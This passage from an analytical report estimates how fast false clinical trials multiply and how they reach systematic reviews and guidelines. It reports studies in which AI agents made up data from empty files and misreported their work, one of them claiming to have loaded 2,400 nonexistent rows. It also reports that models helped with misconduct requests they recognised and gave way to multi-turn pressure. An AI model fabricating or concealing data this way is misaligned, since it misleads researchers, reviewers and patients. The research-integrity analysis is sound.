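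Most known false trials also seem to come from outside paper mills. Xu and colleagues found a paper-mill tag on only 12.9% of retracted trials. The others include the work of individual researchers who invented or altered their own data, as Cruz was suspected of doing with mannitol. There is no obvious reason for that kind of fraud to grow at the same rate as paper mills' output, though AI could make it easier too.

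### How retractions bend the curve

Retractions can be counted for trials alone, but they are a poor measure of how fast the supply of fake papers grows, because journals retract in bursts. *Mapping retracted articles and exploring regional differences in China, 2012–2023* reports between 253 and 325 retracted articles a year by Chinese authors from 2012 to 2018, and 5,668 in 2023. Steady growth from 2018 to 2023 would imply a doubling time of little more than a year. But over the same period, the publisher Wiley withdrew nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill articles from the journals of Hindawi, which it had bought. Much of the jump probably reflects this clean-up of older papers. Xu and colleagues report similar jumps in retracted trials in 2011 and 2023.

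Sorting retractions by year of publication, as Richardson and colleagues did, removes the bursts but undercounts fake papers from recent years. Suppose journals eventually retract 100 of the trials published each year. Given the delays that Xu and colleagues measured, at any given moment they will have retracted about 25 of the trials from a year ago, 50 from just under two years ago and 75 from seven and a half years ago. A constant supply of fake papers would therefore look like a steep decline.

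An analyst can divide each year's count of retracted papers by the fraction of eventual retractions that journals should have made by now. This correction will still be too small, because the known delays leave out the slowest retractions, which haven't happened yet.

The same effect can make journals seem to retract papers faster than they do. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, found that retraction took an average of 49.8 months for articles published up to 2002 and 23.8 months for later ones. They concluded that journals had probably sped up, but noted that some recent articles needing retraction might not have been discovered yet. *Retractions in cancer research* shows an even sharper drop, from almost 24 years for papers published before 1995 to 2.3 years for those from 2005 to 2014. Some of that drop is an artefact of stopping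 the count around 2015, and only two of the 571 retracted papers were published that year.

Investigators' lists also drop off in the most recent years. Richardson and colleagues mapped 2,213 articles that readers had reported for sharing images with other articles. About 21% were published in each of 2019 and 2020, but only 6% in 2021 and 2% from 2022 on. Paper mills may have stopped reusing images, or readers may not have checked the newer papers yet. Either way, a growth rate fitted through those last years would not measure how fast the supply of fake papers is growing.

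Rising effort to detect fake papers therefore makes their growth look too fast, while the delay in discovering them makes it look too slow near the end of the series. These errors don't cancel out because they affect different years.

### Three doubling times for false trials

The slow case, 15 years, assumes that false trials keep their current share of a literature that grows at the general pace, and that AI has no effect.

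The middle case assumes that 13% of false trials come from mills, in line with their share of retracted trials, and that the rest grow only as fast as the literature. If mill trials double every 1.5 years, the total number of false trials takes a little over four years to double. If mill trials double every 2.5 years, as the corrected classifier results suggest and close to ARDA's figure, the total takes about six and a half years. A doubling time of five years lies between the two. Growth would speed up later in this scenario as mills' share of the total rises.

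The fast case applies the 1.5-year doubling time to all false trials. For this to happen, paper mills, or individuals using AI, would have to fabricate trials about as readily as they have fabricated laboratory papers. The even shorter doubling times for NHANES papers and invented references are a poor guide to trials, because NHANES papers started from almost nothing and used free public data, and inventing a reference takes almost no effort.

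The table starts from the working figure that 10% of published trials are false and lets genuine trials double every 15 years.

| Case | Doubling time | Growth per year | False trials per year after 3 years | False trials per year after 5 years | False share of new trials after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 15 years | 5% | 1.1 times today's | 1.3 times | 10% |
| Middle | 5 years | 15% | 1.5 times | 2 times | 15% |
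| Fast | 1.5 years | 59% | 4 times | 10 times | 47% |

If false trials had doubled every 1.5 years until they reached 10% of all trials, as in the fast case, only about one trial in 600 would have been false ten years ago. Carlisle's 2017 test of published trials found extreme results in about one in 60, and it could detect only fabrication that distorted the patients' baseline figures. Some of those results will have been honest mistakes, but almost certainly not the nine out of ten that the fast case would require. The middle case implies that about 4% of trials were false ten years ago, which fits his result better. The fast case therefore cannot describe the past and makes sense only as a forecast of what happens if AI changes the economics of faking a trial.

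In the fast case, about 28% of new trials would be false after three years, and nearly half after five. Editors and reviewers would surely notice before the five-year mark, so forecasts that extend the fast case beyond about three years should assume that they respond.

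## What AI changes for someone who fakes a trial

The fast case, in which false trials double every year and a half, would require AI to make trials much easier to fake. A convincing fake needs a written report, tables of results, patient data in case an editor asks for them, a registry entry, an ethics approval, named authors and a journal that will publish it. AI now lets a fabricator produce the report, tables and data with very little effort. It helps much less with the rest, which depends on records and people the fabricator does not control.

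| What the fake needs | What AI contributes | What AI cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A full report in minutes | Very little |
| Tables | Plausible figures in the usual format | A real measurement behind each figure |
| Patient data | A spreadsheet that sometimes passes forensic checks | Hospital records, samples and patients |
| Registration | A draft entry | An earlier date on the entry |
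| Ethics approval | A draft letter | A matching record at the committee |
| Authors | Invented names | Real people who gain from the paper and will answer for it |
| A journal | Help with letters and replies | An editor's decision |

### Words, tables and paperwork

The text is the cheapest part of a fake trial to produce. For *Evaluating a Large Language Model's Ability* (2025), researchers used ChatGPT to write two full-length health-science papers from datasets it had also made up. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, cite an automated research system called FARS that completed 100 papers in 228 hours without human help, at an average cost of $1,040 each. A paper with invented results would presumably cost less, because there is no research to run.

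Invented tables are also hard to spot by eye. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, showed three doctoral students 50 tables from computing papers, half of them fabricated by AI. The students scored 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three readers is a very small sample, and the study included no clinical tables, but trial reports follow stricter conventions than computing papers, so they are probably no harder to imitate.

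Checking whether a trial is registered exposes few fakes, since nearly all the problematic trials at *Anaesthesia* were. The registration date is more useful, because a fabricator who wants the trial to look registered in advance has to wait as long as a real one would have taken, and AI can't shorten that wait. Where reviewers insist on advance registration, trials that people decided to fake after chatbots arrived will therefore reach reviews a year or more later than they otherwise would.

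Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) lists a journal's investigation of a heart-device paper that gave another trial's registration number. That could be a clerical error, and the listing does not mention AI.

A model can draft an ethics approval letter but can't put a copy in the committee's files. The missing copy can expose the fake only if reviewers ask the committee, and they rarely do.

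A paper under an invented name is of little use to anyone, since it earns nobody a promotion. In *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, Hong (2025), an associate editor of a scientific journal, describes submissions from fake authors that were published papers altered by AI, and asks why anyone would send them. Paper mills make their money from real people who want their names on a paper, and AI does not increase the number of those people.

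### Inventing the patients

Spreadsheets have been the best place to catch a fabricator, as Carlisle's work showed, partly because most of the false data in them were crude. If AI can produce a clean spreadsheet, checking spreadsheets will become less useful for catching fabricators.

In November 2023 Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare reported that they had used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to invent a trial comparing two kinds of corneal transplant. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) describes the dataset, which had 160 men and 140 women with keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea, and showed better results for one operation. A real trial with 77 participants had found in 2010 that the two operations gave similar results for up to two years.

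*Nature* asked the Manchester biostatistician Jack Wilkinson, who later led the work on the INSPECT-SR checklist, and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the data. They found names that did not match the patients' sex, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no relation between eye test results before and after surgery. In *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, the epidemiologist Matthias Wjst used a quick script to find seven flaws, including weekend operations and the absence of any missing values. But he did not expect a strong relation between the eye tests, so the experts disagreed about what counted as a flaw.

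Wilkinson was not very worried. He told Hanson in *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge* that every GPT dataset he had looked at so far was "pretty poor" and would fail even modest scrutiny. He also argued that "low-skill fabricators" commit most data fraud, and that people who don't know what real data look like can't ask a chatbot for realistic data. Taloni replied that a fabricator would keep trying and could correct each flaw as it came up.

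Taloni, Coco and colleagues, now including Wjst, then tested that reply in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025). They invented three studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease, and generated 12 datasets with the standard GPT-4o model. Forensic tests found 103 signs of fabrication in 304 tests (33.9%), an average of 8.6 per dataset. Mismatched names, weekend visits and missing correlations between variables each came up 12 times, and wrongly calculated ages nine times.

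The team then built a customised version of the model that took those results into account, and generated another 12 datasets. This time 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found signs of fabrication, and four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic. The other eight still had oddly shaped distributions or other problems. Genuine data fail about one conventional statistical test in 20 by chance, so 4.6% is close to what a real trial might show, though that failure rate doesn't apply to some of the checks, such as the one for weekend visits.

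Wilkinson was right about what an unskilled user got from the standard model. His second argument has held up less well, because a customised model stores its builder's expertise, so the next user doesn't need any. Four passes in 12 is also a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 65%. Igiogbe (2026) points out in *Can AI learn to fake a clinical trial?*, an article in the Imperial College student newspaper, that the datasets were deliberately simple and that people helped the model to distribute the variables. A large trial with dozens of measurements for each patient would be harder to invent.

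However, the team generated its data in November 2024, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. The main addition since then is the agent, a model that runs code and works through a long task by itself. Igiogbe argues that the time and statistical effort needed to fake a trial used to deter people, and that an autonomous model could take over checking and correcting the data.

Huang and colleagues trained a detector on tables invented by GPT-4o. It scored 0.987 on that model's tables and 0.883 on tables from the newer GPT-5.2. The drop shows that a test built for one generation of fakes loses accuracy on the next, but it doesn't prove that the newer fakes are better, because detectors usually do worse on unfamiliar models. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) concludes that automatic checks still miss most fabricated patient data. Since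 models have improved so much, a forecaster should treat a pass rate of one in three as a low estimate of what a skilled user could now achieve against the same tests.

### Whether models refuse to help

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, which could hold back fabricators. In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) wrote 270 research scenarios in biomedicine, social science and machine learning. Each scenario had one legitimate version and four that asked for help with misconduct, ranging from open to heavily disguised. They gave every version to 16 models released between 2024 and 2026. Another model judged the answers, and its judgments closely matched those of three people on a sample of 1,000 answers.

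On average, the models refused 79.4% of the most open requests and 28.3% of the most disguised ones. Newer models mostly refused more often than older ones, but the gap between open and disguised requests remained. Fabrication was among the categories with weaker refusals. Among the most open requests, the models refused 76.2% of those that described deliberate misconduct and 71.6% of those that presented the misconduct as a shortcut under pressure.

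AI models often help with research misconduct even when they can recognize it. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) asked eight models whether each request involved misconduct. The models identified 91% of the most disguised requests but refused only 33% of them when asked to do the work. Of all the requests that each model identified as misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% and GPT-4o with 72.5%. Adding standing instructions about research integrity raised refusals from 58% to 86% or 87%, depending on the wording, while refusals of legitimate requests rose from 2% to 4% or 6%. Companies could therefore close much of the gap between recognizing misconduct and refusing it, with a small increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

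Longer conversations weaken refusals. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 models by Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher acting in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, the founder of arXiv, which hosts papers before peer review. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked once. Over several exchanges, every model helped with at least some requests, if only by giving useful information. Anthropic's Claude models resisted the most. Claude also did most of the work of designing and running the test, which is awkward, but the ranking fits the result from Meguimtsop and Acuna of the University of Colorado. In a stricter test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 produced material that someone could use fraudulently about 1% of the time, compared with more than 30% for xAI's Grok-3.

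None of these studies tested requests for a complete clinical trial, so the percentages don't apply directly. A determined fabricator also needs only one model that will comply, so the most permissive model matters more than the average. Companies can't simply block all invented patient data, because statisticians have legitimate reasons to simulate patients, such as planning the size of a trial. Refusals probably deter some casual users, but they are unlikely to reduce the number of false trials much while permissive models remain available.

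### Agents that invent data unasked

AI can also put false data into a study when nobody intends fraud. Yang and colleagues gave seven models 33 research tasks in which the only honest response was to report that the task could not be done. Each model worked as an agent that could run code, read files and write a report. Human annotators found a problem in 34.2% of the 231 runs and explicit misconduct in 15.6% (36 runs).

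The results for missing data are the most relevant to trials. In three of the tasks the data file was empty, and all seven models made up data and wrote a report, differing only in whether they disclosed it. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the fewest cases of misconduct overall, with one in 33 tasks. In that case the file of machine-sensor readings contained only column headings, but the agent reported loading 2,400 rows, calculated statistics from them and issued a maintenance schedule.

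When Yang and colleagues removed the instructions pressing agents to finish the task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The agents invented data just as often but disclosed it more often. *The more you automate, the less you see* (2026) describes the same behaviour in automated research systems, which sometimes replaced, altered or synthesised a dataset without disclosing this in the final report. It argues that reviewers can't detect many such failures from the paper alone.

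This could easily happen in a small trial where some patients dropped out. If a doctor gives the spreadsheet to an agent and the agent fills the gaps without a note, the published trial is false because some of its data are invented, even though the doctor did nothing dishonest. Large trials have some protection, because statisticians usually fix the analysis in advance and keep a locked copy of the data. No study seems to have measured how often agents do this with real trial data, so a forecast can only account for it by raising the upper end of the supply estimate.

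### Evidence outside the spreadsheet

AI still can't supply the identities of real patients, which a neurologist took from his own clinic to fake participants in a 1990s trial. Igiogbe recounts how the Second European Stroke Prevention Study enrolled 7,040 patients at 60 centres, 438 of them at the centre he ran in Almelo in the Netherlands. A court confirmed that at least 349 of the 438 had never taken part.

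The blood pressure and laboratory results he reported varied too little, and his centre reported no minor side effects at all, although one of the drugs is known to cause headaches. A current AI model could probably have avoided both mistakes. But a laboratory found in 1993 that the blood samples his centre sent in were all a mixture drawn from a few people, and nearly all the patients investigators interviewed said they had never enrolled.

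Wjst made the same point about the 2023 dataset, which would have had no registry entry, written procedures or backup data to show an inquiry. The limbic's *Top-cited scientists linked to quarter of retracted RCTs* cites commentators who looked at the six researchers with the worst records of fabrication. Besides the scale of their fabrication, the six stood out because their institutions had followed up on whistleblowers' concerns and journal editors had confirmed that the original patient or laboratory data did not exist.

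These checks only work when somebody asks for the evidence. The stroke trial had organisers who collected blood from every centre, and they still took a year to get from their first suspicion to proof. A trial at a single hospital, like all the problematic ones at *Anaesthesia*, has no outside organiser. The lack of blood, records and patients therefore limits how long a fake survives an investigation, but does little to limit how many fakes journals publish.

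### AI-fabricated trials found in journals

Few if any AI-fabricated trials have been confirmed. Retraction Watch's AI coverage from May to November 2026, which includes *‘Give this paper a good review’*, has no randomised trial whose patient data came from a language model. It describes an editorial and a high-school student's ethics paper, both with fake references, and an engineering paper with a hidden instruction meant to win praise from AI reviewers. The nearest case is a survey of 1,923 adults that a psychology journal retracted because the author refused to share the data. Nobody has established that AI produced the data.

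A leading medical journal has had one confirmed case of undisclosed AI use, but it did not involve a trial. Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026) reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* withdrew a patient image that the authors had processed with AI without saying so. The authors say the original images and medical records exist and that their clinical conclusions stand.

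This absence is weak evidence, because almost no AI-fabricated trials would have been confirmed by now. Suppose that journals published 1,000 such trials in 2025 and will eventually retract 5% of them, or 50. The 5% is a reasonable guess because journals have retracted about 1,330 trials in total, while the working figure of 10% implies roughly 1,000 false trials a year. Given the usual delays, about 40% of the 50 retractions, or 20, would have happened by December 2026.

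Few of the 20 notices would mention AI, since an editor who learns that there are no original records has no need to find out whether AI made up the numbers. If one in ten did, we would expect two confirmed cases, with about a 14% chance of seeing none. With 200 such trials instead of 1,000, the expected number falls to 0.4 and seeing none becomes the most likely outcome. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore evidence against there having been thousands of AI-fabricated trials in 2025, but not against hundreds.

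### More fakes, or better ones?

Some writers expect AI to lead to many more fake studies. *Scientific slop* (2026) argues that forgery no longer takes skill, that paper mills can now work on an industrial scale, and that forensic experts are bound to lose the arms race against them, since "generating plausible data is cheap" and checking it is slow. Semafor's *AI is prepared to commit science fraud, research finds* (2026) relays an economist's argument that fraudulent scientists could increase their output as a romance novelist did, going from 10 books a year to 200 with ChatGPT.

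But unlike a novelist, who can self-publish, a fabricator needs an editor's approval. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that submissions to one journal had risen by 42% since ChatGPT appeared. That is a lot of extra work for editors, but it is far less than a twentyfold rise, and it includes honest papers. Gatekeepers have also begun to respond. ArXiv now bans authors for a year if their papers contain invented references or other obvious AI output.

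Journals are a weaker barrier than this suggests. Wiley's clean-up of the Hindawi journals shows that paper mills could get thousands of papers published before chatbots existed, and publishers that charge authors per article have a reason to accept more. Demand probably limits mills more than journals do, because a mill gains nothing from fakes that nobody buys.

A simple calculation shows how much cheaper fabrication could matter. Let s be the share of a fake trial's cost that pays for writing and inventing data, and suppose that AI reduces this part to nearly zero. If customers go on spending the same total, mills can sell 1/(1 − s) times as many fakes:

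- With s at one quarter, output rises by a third.
- With s at one half, it doubles.
- With s at three quarters, it quadruples, which matches the fast case after three years.
- A rise like the novelist's would need s to be 95%.

No published figure for s seems to exist. Three quarters looks high, because AI does not change journal fees, the mill's profit or the cost of finding customers. The formula also leaves out the possibility that lower prices bring in enough new customers to raise the total further.

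Mills also seem to account for only a small part of the problem. For a lone doctor, the main deterrents to faking a trial are effort and risk. AI removes most of the effort, which may tempt people who would never have managed it before. It doesn't change how many patients one doctor can plausibly claim to have treated, or what a hospital inquiry can do to a career. For these reasons, the middle case remains the best starting point for forecasting supply, though the fast case is a serious possibility.

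The evidence that AI will make fakes harder to catch is stronger. This could happen without any new fabricators, if the existing ones stopped copying blocks of rows by hand. In the last year of his study, Carlisle judged 35 of 212 submissions (17%) to be zombies. If the people behind those 35 had used data as good as the refined sets that Taloni and colleagues made, and if his checks had worked about as well as theirs, he would have caught about 23 and reported 11%. His figure would have been a third lower, even though the number of false trials was the same.

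## How often and how soon false trials enter systematic reviews

A false trial can distort a meta-analysis only if reviewers find it and pool it, and many published trials are never pooled. Researchers can't track false trials that nobody has detected, so most of the evidence on how often reviews include false trials comes from trials that journals have retracted.

### Following 1,330 retracted trials

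The largest study of this kind is VITALITY, which Xu and colleagues published in the BMJ in April 2025. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus for papers citing their 1,330 retracted trials and found 82,398 citations. They then selected the English-language systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of the trials in a comparison of two treatments. Trained students extracted the data behind each affected meta-analysis, and the team recalculated the result with and without the retracted trials.

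Reviewers had pooled 312 of the 1,330 retracted trials (23.5%). These trials appeared in 847 reviews and 4,095 meta-analyses, since one review often analyses several outcomes. The typical affected meta-analysis contained a single retracted trial, which made up about a sixth of its trials.

The team could exactly reproduce 3,902 of the meta-analyses from the published data. Removing the retracted trials changed many of them:

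| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The effect switched direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

The percentages are adjusted for overlap, because the same trial can appear in many meta-analyses. The unadjusted percentages are a little higher. For example, 392 of the 3,902 (10%) switched direction.

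Some of these changes in significance would have happened whichever trial was removed. A meta-analysis of six trials will sometimes cross the threshold of significance when it loses one, even if that trial was genuine, and Xu and colleagues did not report removing genuine trials for comparison. This seems to matter, because removing retracted trials changed significance about as often when journals had retracted them over data problems (15.7% of meta-analyses) as when the retraction had nothing to do with data (16.0%). The headline percentage therefore shows how much reviews depended on trials that journals have since withdrawn, not how far false data had pushed the results.

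In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial. Xu and colleagues treated this as a special case of a change in direction and significance, so these meta-analyses may account for most of the 218 behind the 3.9% figure.

Smaller studies disagree about how much removing retracted data changes results. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites one study of 229 meta-analyses in which removal made no significant difference, and another of 22 in which it altered more than half. One possible reason is the number of trials in each meta-analysis. In VITALITY, which is far larger than either study, the odds of switching direction were 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses with ten trials as for those with 20 or more, so a sample of small meta-analyses will look more fragile.

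### Three reviews per trial, or two-thirds of one

VITALITY examined 1,330 retracted trials, and reviewers had pooled 312 of them in 847 systematic reviews. Its average of about three contaminated reviews per trial covers only those 312 (847/312 = 2.7). The average across all 1,330 is 0.64.

If journals publish 1,000 false trials in a year, about 640 reviews will be contaminated, not the 3,000 that multiplying by three gives. The correct multiplier is 0.64 for all published false trials, or 2.7 if the forecaster has already multiplied by the inclusion rate. Both multipliers will overstate the number of contaminated reviews if false trials become common, because some reviews will include several of them.

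The same problem affects the guideline figures. Xu and colleagues searched for guidelines that drew on the 68 reviews whose results had changed most, and found 157 documents. They describe this as about three guidelines per contaminated review, but 157 divided by 68 is 2.3, and the calculation leaves out the other 779 reviews. Across all the retracted trials, there was about one guideline document for every eight or nine trials.

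Only 89 of the 157 documents were clinical practice guidelines. Most of the rest were consensus statements and position papers. A guideline can cite a distorted review without using the distorted result. For instance, journals had retracted 16 of the 19 trials behind one review's comparison of droperidol with a rival drug, but the 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery cited the review without using that comparison.

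It is harder to tell whether a retracted trial affected the advice in a 2019 Canadian guideline on unexplained infertility. The guideline advised against using aromatase inhibitors alone because it judged them no better than the older drug clomiphene. One review it drew on included the trial and found no clear difference between the aromatase inhibitor letrozole and clomiphene in the number of dominant follicles, the ones likely to release an egg. Without the trial, women on letrozole had 0.2 more dominant follicles on average, a statistically significant difference. But such a small difference doesn't show that more women would become pregnant, so the advice might well have been the same. VITALITY did not test whether any of the 157 documents would have made different recommendations.

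### What a retraction check could have caught

Searching for retractions could have helped only the 38% of the 847 reviews that were published after a journal had retracted one of their trials. Two other studies found similar shares. Gavi's *Retracted papers are used in clinical guidelines* reports that researchers in Japan found 127 reviews and guidelines that cited already retracted trials without caution, and 239 that included trials journals retracted later, so 35% were published after the retraction. The share was 32% in a study of paper-mill articles, which the next part of this section describes.

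So checking for retractions before publication would have spared roughly a third of the affected reviews. It would prevent a much smaller share of all uses of false trials, because journals never retract most of them. If journals eventually retract 5% of false trials, the guess in the previous section, and about a third of the uses come after the retraction, then perfect checking would prevent about 2% of all uses. Reviewers should still check, since it takes little effort, but it would barely change a forecast.

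Reviewers often skip even this check or miss what it would show. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites an analysis in which over 94% of post-retraction citations in biomedicine did not mention the retraction. Cochrane reviews have a similar gap. *Research integrity within systematic reviews* found 42 that had excluded studies by authors with 24 or more retractions. All 42 excluded the studies for failing ordinary entry criteria, and none cited the authors' retractions.

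Reviewers could still correct the other 62% once a journal retracts one of the trials, but they rarely do. According to Gavi, fewer than one in 20 of the 239 documents were corrected after the retraction, and none of the 127 that had used an already retracted trial were within two years. Journals are also slow to warn reviewers. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that journals take 22.1 months to publish a first correction after someone submits a concern about a trial.

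### Why another study found only 0.15%

*Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (Tang and Cai, 2025, JAMA Network Open) reports a rate that looks far more reassuring. Tang and Cai compared the reference lists of 200,000 life-science systematic reviews from 2013 to 2024 with 10,409 retracted articles tagged as paper-mill products. They found 512 reviews with valid citations to these articles and read them in full. Of these, 299 (0.15% of all the reviews) had used a paper-mill article as evidence, either by pooling it or by relying on it in the results.

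The 0.15% is far lower than VITALITY's 23.5% mainly because it is a share of all reviews, nearly all of which cite nothing on the list, whereas VITALITY's figure is a share of retracted trials. VITALITY's 847 reviews would be only 0.35% of the 240,170 that Tang and Cai's search found before a database limit cut the number to 200,000. The share was similar in Cochrane, where 32 of 9,323 reviews (0.3%) had pooled a study by an author with 24 or more retractions.

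The list of articles was also a poor match for reviews of treatments. Paper mills mostly produce laboratory papers, which such reviews don't use, and only 12.9% of retracted trials carry a paper-mill tag. Tang and Cai found 385 uses of the 10,409 articles, about 4 per 100, whereas VITALITY found 64 affected reviews per 100 trials. Tang and Cai matched references by digital identifier, so they would have missed any without one.

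Both studies count only false papers that journals have already retracted. If 10% of published trials are false, the working figure here, a review that pooled just two random trials would have a 19% chance of including a false one. False trials cluster in certain topics, so the real share of contaminated reviews is probably lower than 19%, but it must be many times 0.15%.

The yearly counts in the same study rose from one affected review in 2015 to 105 in 2023, then fell to 65 in 2024. The rise is equivalent to doubling every 14 months, but much of it follows the wave of paper-mill retractions. Tang and Cai suggest that the fall may reflect recent fakes that nobody has identified yet. Neither the rise nor the fall is therefore a good measure of how fast reviews are being contaminated.

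One of the affected reviews used at least five paper-mill articles. In January 2023, the US government cited that review in a rule that added uterine cancer to the health conditions it links to the World Trade Center attacks. Tang and Cai did not assess whether the fake articles had affected the review's findings or the rule.

### Guidelines that cite a network that doesn't exist

Paper-mill work can also reach guidelines without passing through a review. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis, posted on 31 August 2026, of nearly 2,000 papers in which at least one author claimed to belong to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a scheme for selling authorship. Papers naming the network began to appear in 2019, often with co-authors in several countries. The analysis found that clinical guidelines, patents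 and policy documents frequently cite these papers.

Digital Science's *Taxpayers money awarded to researchers associated with fictitious network* (2025) had earlier found a much smaller output from the network, just over 120 publications from 2019 to 2022, with 331 authors. Later papers might explain part of the sixteenfold difference, but probably not all of it, so the two counts may well have used different rules for what belongs to the network. *Beyond Retractions* (2026) reports that the network's authors cited one another and acknowledged a fake funder, and that retractions have dealt with only part of the output.

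This is weaker evidence about false trials than it first appears, because a paper with purchased authorship can still report real data, and a guideline may cite a paper as background without basing any advice on it. The analysis does support one of the direct routes that Xu and colleagues described, from a paper straight into a guideline, which VITALITY's 157 documents do not cover.

### How often reviewers use ordinary trials

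A false trial that nobody suspects should enter systematic reviews about as often as a genuine trial of the same kind, so genuine trials are a useful comparison.

| Trials | Share that reached a review | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,330 retracted trials | 23.5% | Pooled in a meta-analysis |
| 691 German and international trials | 52% | Cited by a systematic review |
| 213 trials in severe brain injury | 78% | Included in a systematic review |

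The middle row comes from *Investigator initiated trials versus industry sponsored trials*. Reviews had cited about 60% of the publicly funded trials but only 38% of the international company trials. Companies rarely fund trials that are later retracted, so the publicly funded ones are the closer match to retracted trials, although a trial with a public grant is probably better known than a small unfunded study at one hospital.

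The brain-injury figure is from Synnot, Bragge and colleagues (2018), in *The currency, completeness and quality of systematic reviews*. Of the 46 trials that no review had included, 29 tested treatments that nobody had reviewed. The other 17 were too recent for the existing reviews or outside their scope. The 78% is probably too high, because the team found some of its trials in the reviews' own lists of included studies.

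A review can also cite or include a trial without pooling its results. In Tang and Cai's data, 385 of the 618 citations to paper-mill articles (62%) contributed to a review's evidence. Applying that share to the 52% gives an inclusion rate of about 32%. The true figure could be higher, because the typical cited trial appeared in four reviews and only one of them has to pool it for the trial to count.

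### How long a trial waits

*The timing and frequency of trial inclusion in systematic reviews* examined 668 trials of drugs for type 2 diabetes and found a median of 76.1 weeks, or about a year and a half, between a trial's publication and its first inclusion in a review. That is probably quicker than usual, because diabetes drugs attract many reviews and the sample contains only trials that had been included in a review by the start of 2017.

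The delay between a false trial's publication and its appearance in a systematic review depends on when someone decides to review the question and how long the team takes to publish after its last search for trials. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* found a median of eight months between the last search and publication. Cochrane's standards require a search within the 12 months before publication, and preferably within six, according to *Publication lag in interventional, RCT-based meta-analyses within top-tier general medical journals*.

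In a field with only one or two reviews, a trial may not be included until a review is updated. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 Cochrane reviews and found that 43% had been updated by June 2017. The median time to an update was 35.4 months. Slow updating delays the entry of a false trial, but it also delays its removal, since Cochrane removes a retracted trial only when it fully updates the review.

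Reviews take further time to reach clinical guidelines. *The impact of Cochrane Reviews that apply network meta-analysis in clinical guidelines* tracked 60 Cochrane reviews that compared several treatments at once. Guidelines had cited 26 of them, 15 within two years of publication and the other 11 up to six years later. A false trial published today would therefore typically take three years or more to affect a guideline through such a review, and most false trials would never affect one this way.

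### Faster reviews and skipped checks

AI tools that search for trials, screen them and extract their data could shorten the part of the lag that reviewers control. If the time from search to publication fell from eight months to two, the median wait in the diabetes study would drop from 76 weeks to about 50. More false trials would then enter reviews before journals retracted them, though this matters little because journals retract so few.

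The effect on checking could matter more. An automated review could look up every trial in a retraction database with almost no effort, which many human teams have failed to do. But software can't speed up some of the most useful checks. When Weeks's team contacted the researchers behind 125 doubtful pregnancy trials, the replies cleared 35 of them, and a review finished in a fortnight would leave little time for anyone to answer. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* notes that no widely adopted system yet combines the available integrity checks, so a team that automates its review today does not get them included. There seems to be no study of whether AI-assisted reviews let in more false trials than others do.

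As reviews become easier to produce, more of them will be published, including bad ones. *The role of reviewers in the era of systematic reviews and meta-analysis* points out that paper mills sell systematic reviews too, because they can recycle existing material without collecting data. Tang and Cai suggest that journals ask whether the most heavily contaminated reviews came from mills. Reviews from mills would raise the number of contaminated reviews per false trial, but they would do less harm than a contaminated Cochrane review if guideline committees ignored them.

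### From retracted trials to undetected ones

Retracted trials are the ones that got caught, and that affects the inclusion rate in both directions.

An undetected false trial remains available to reviewers indefinitely, but a retracted one has less time to be pooled. Half of the VITALITY trials were retracted within 21.3 months of publication, and a typical diabetes trial took about 17 months to reach its first review. If retraction halved the chances of inclusion for the half retracted earliest and did not affect the others, the inclusion rate without any retractions would have been about 31% instead of 23.5%.

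On the other hand, investigators have more reason to examine a trial that an influential review relies on than one that nobody reads, so retracted trials may have entered reviews more often than undetected false trials have. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is.

Retracted trials also cluster, because some authors have dozens of retractions on the same few drugs. One droperidol comparison lost 16 of its 19 trials this way. Undetected false trials are probably more scattered, so the same number would reach more reviews. In addition, 81% of the retracted trials were unregistered, so reviewers who now require registration would exclude them, but nearly all the problematic trials at *Anaesthesia* were registered. AI-fabricated trials, with plausible data and the right paperwork, should look even more like ordinary trials, so the rates for ordinary trials are a better guide than the rates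 for retracted ones.

A reasonable range for the inclusion rate is 25% to 50%, with 35% as a working figure. The low end is close to the VITALITY result, and the high end is close to the share of ordinary trials that reviews cite. The two rough corrections gave 31% and 32%, both probably a little low. At 35%, if each pooled trial appears in 2.7 reviews, a false trial would eventually contaminate about one review on average.

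A lag of one to three years between a false trial's publication and its first inclusion in a review is reasonable. The working figure is two years because most fields have fewer reviews than diabetes. With that lag, most false trials now entering reviews for the first time would date from around 2024. The supply of false trials that year was about three-quarters of today's level in the middle case and about 40% in the fast case. Most of whatever AI has added since then has not yet reached a review.

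## How far a false trial moves a pooled result

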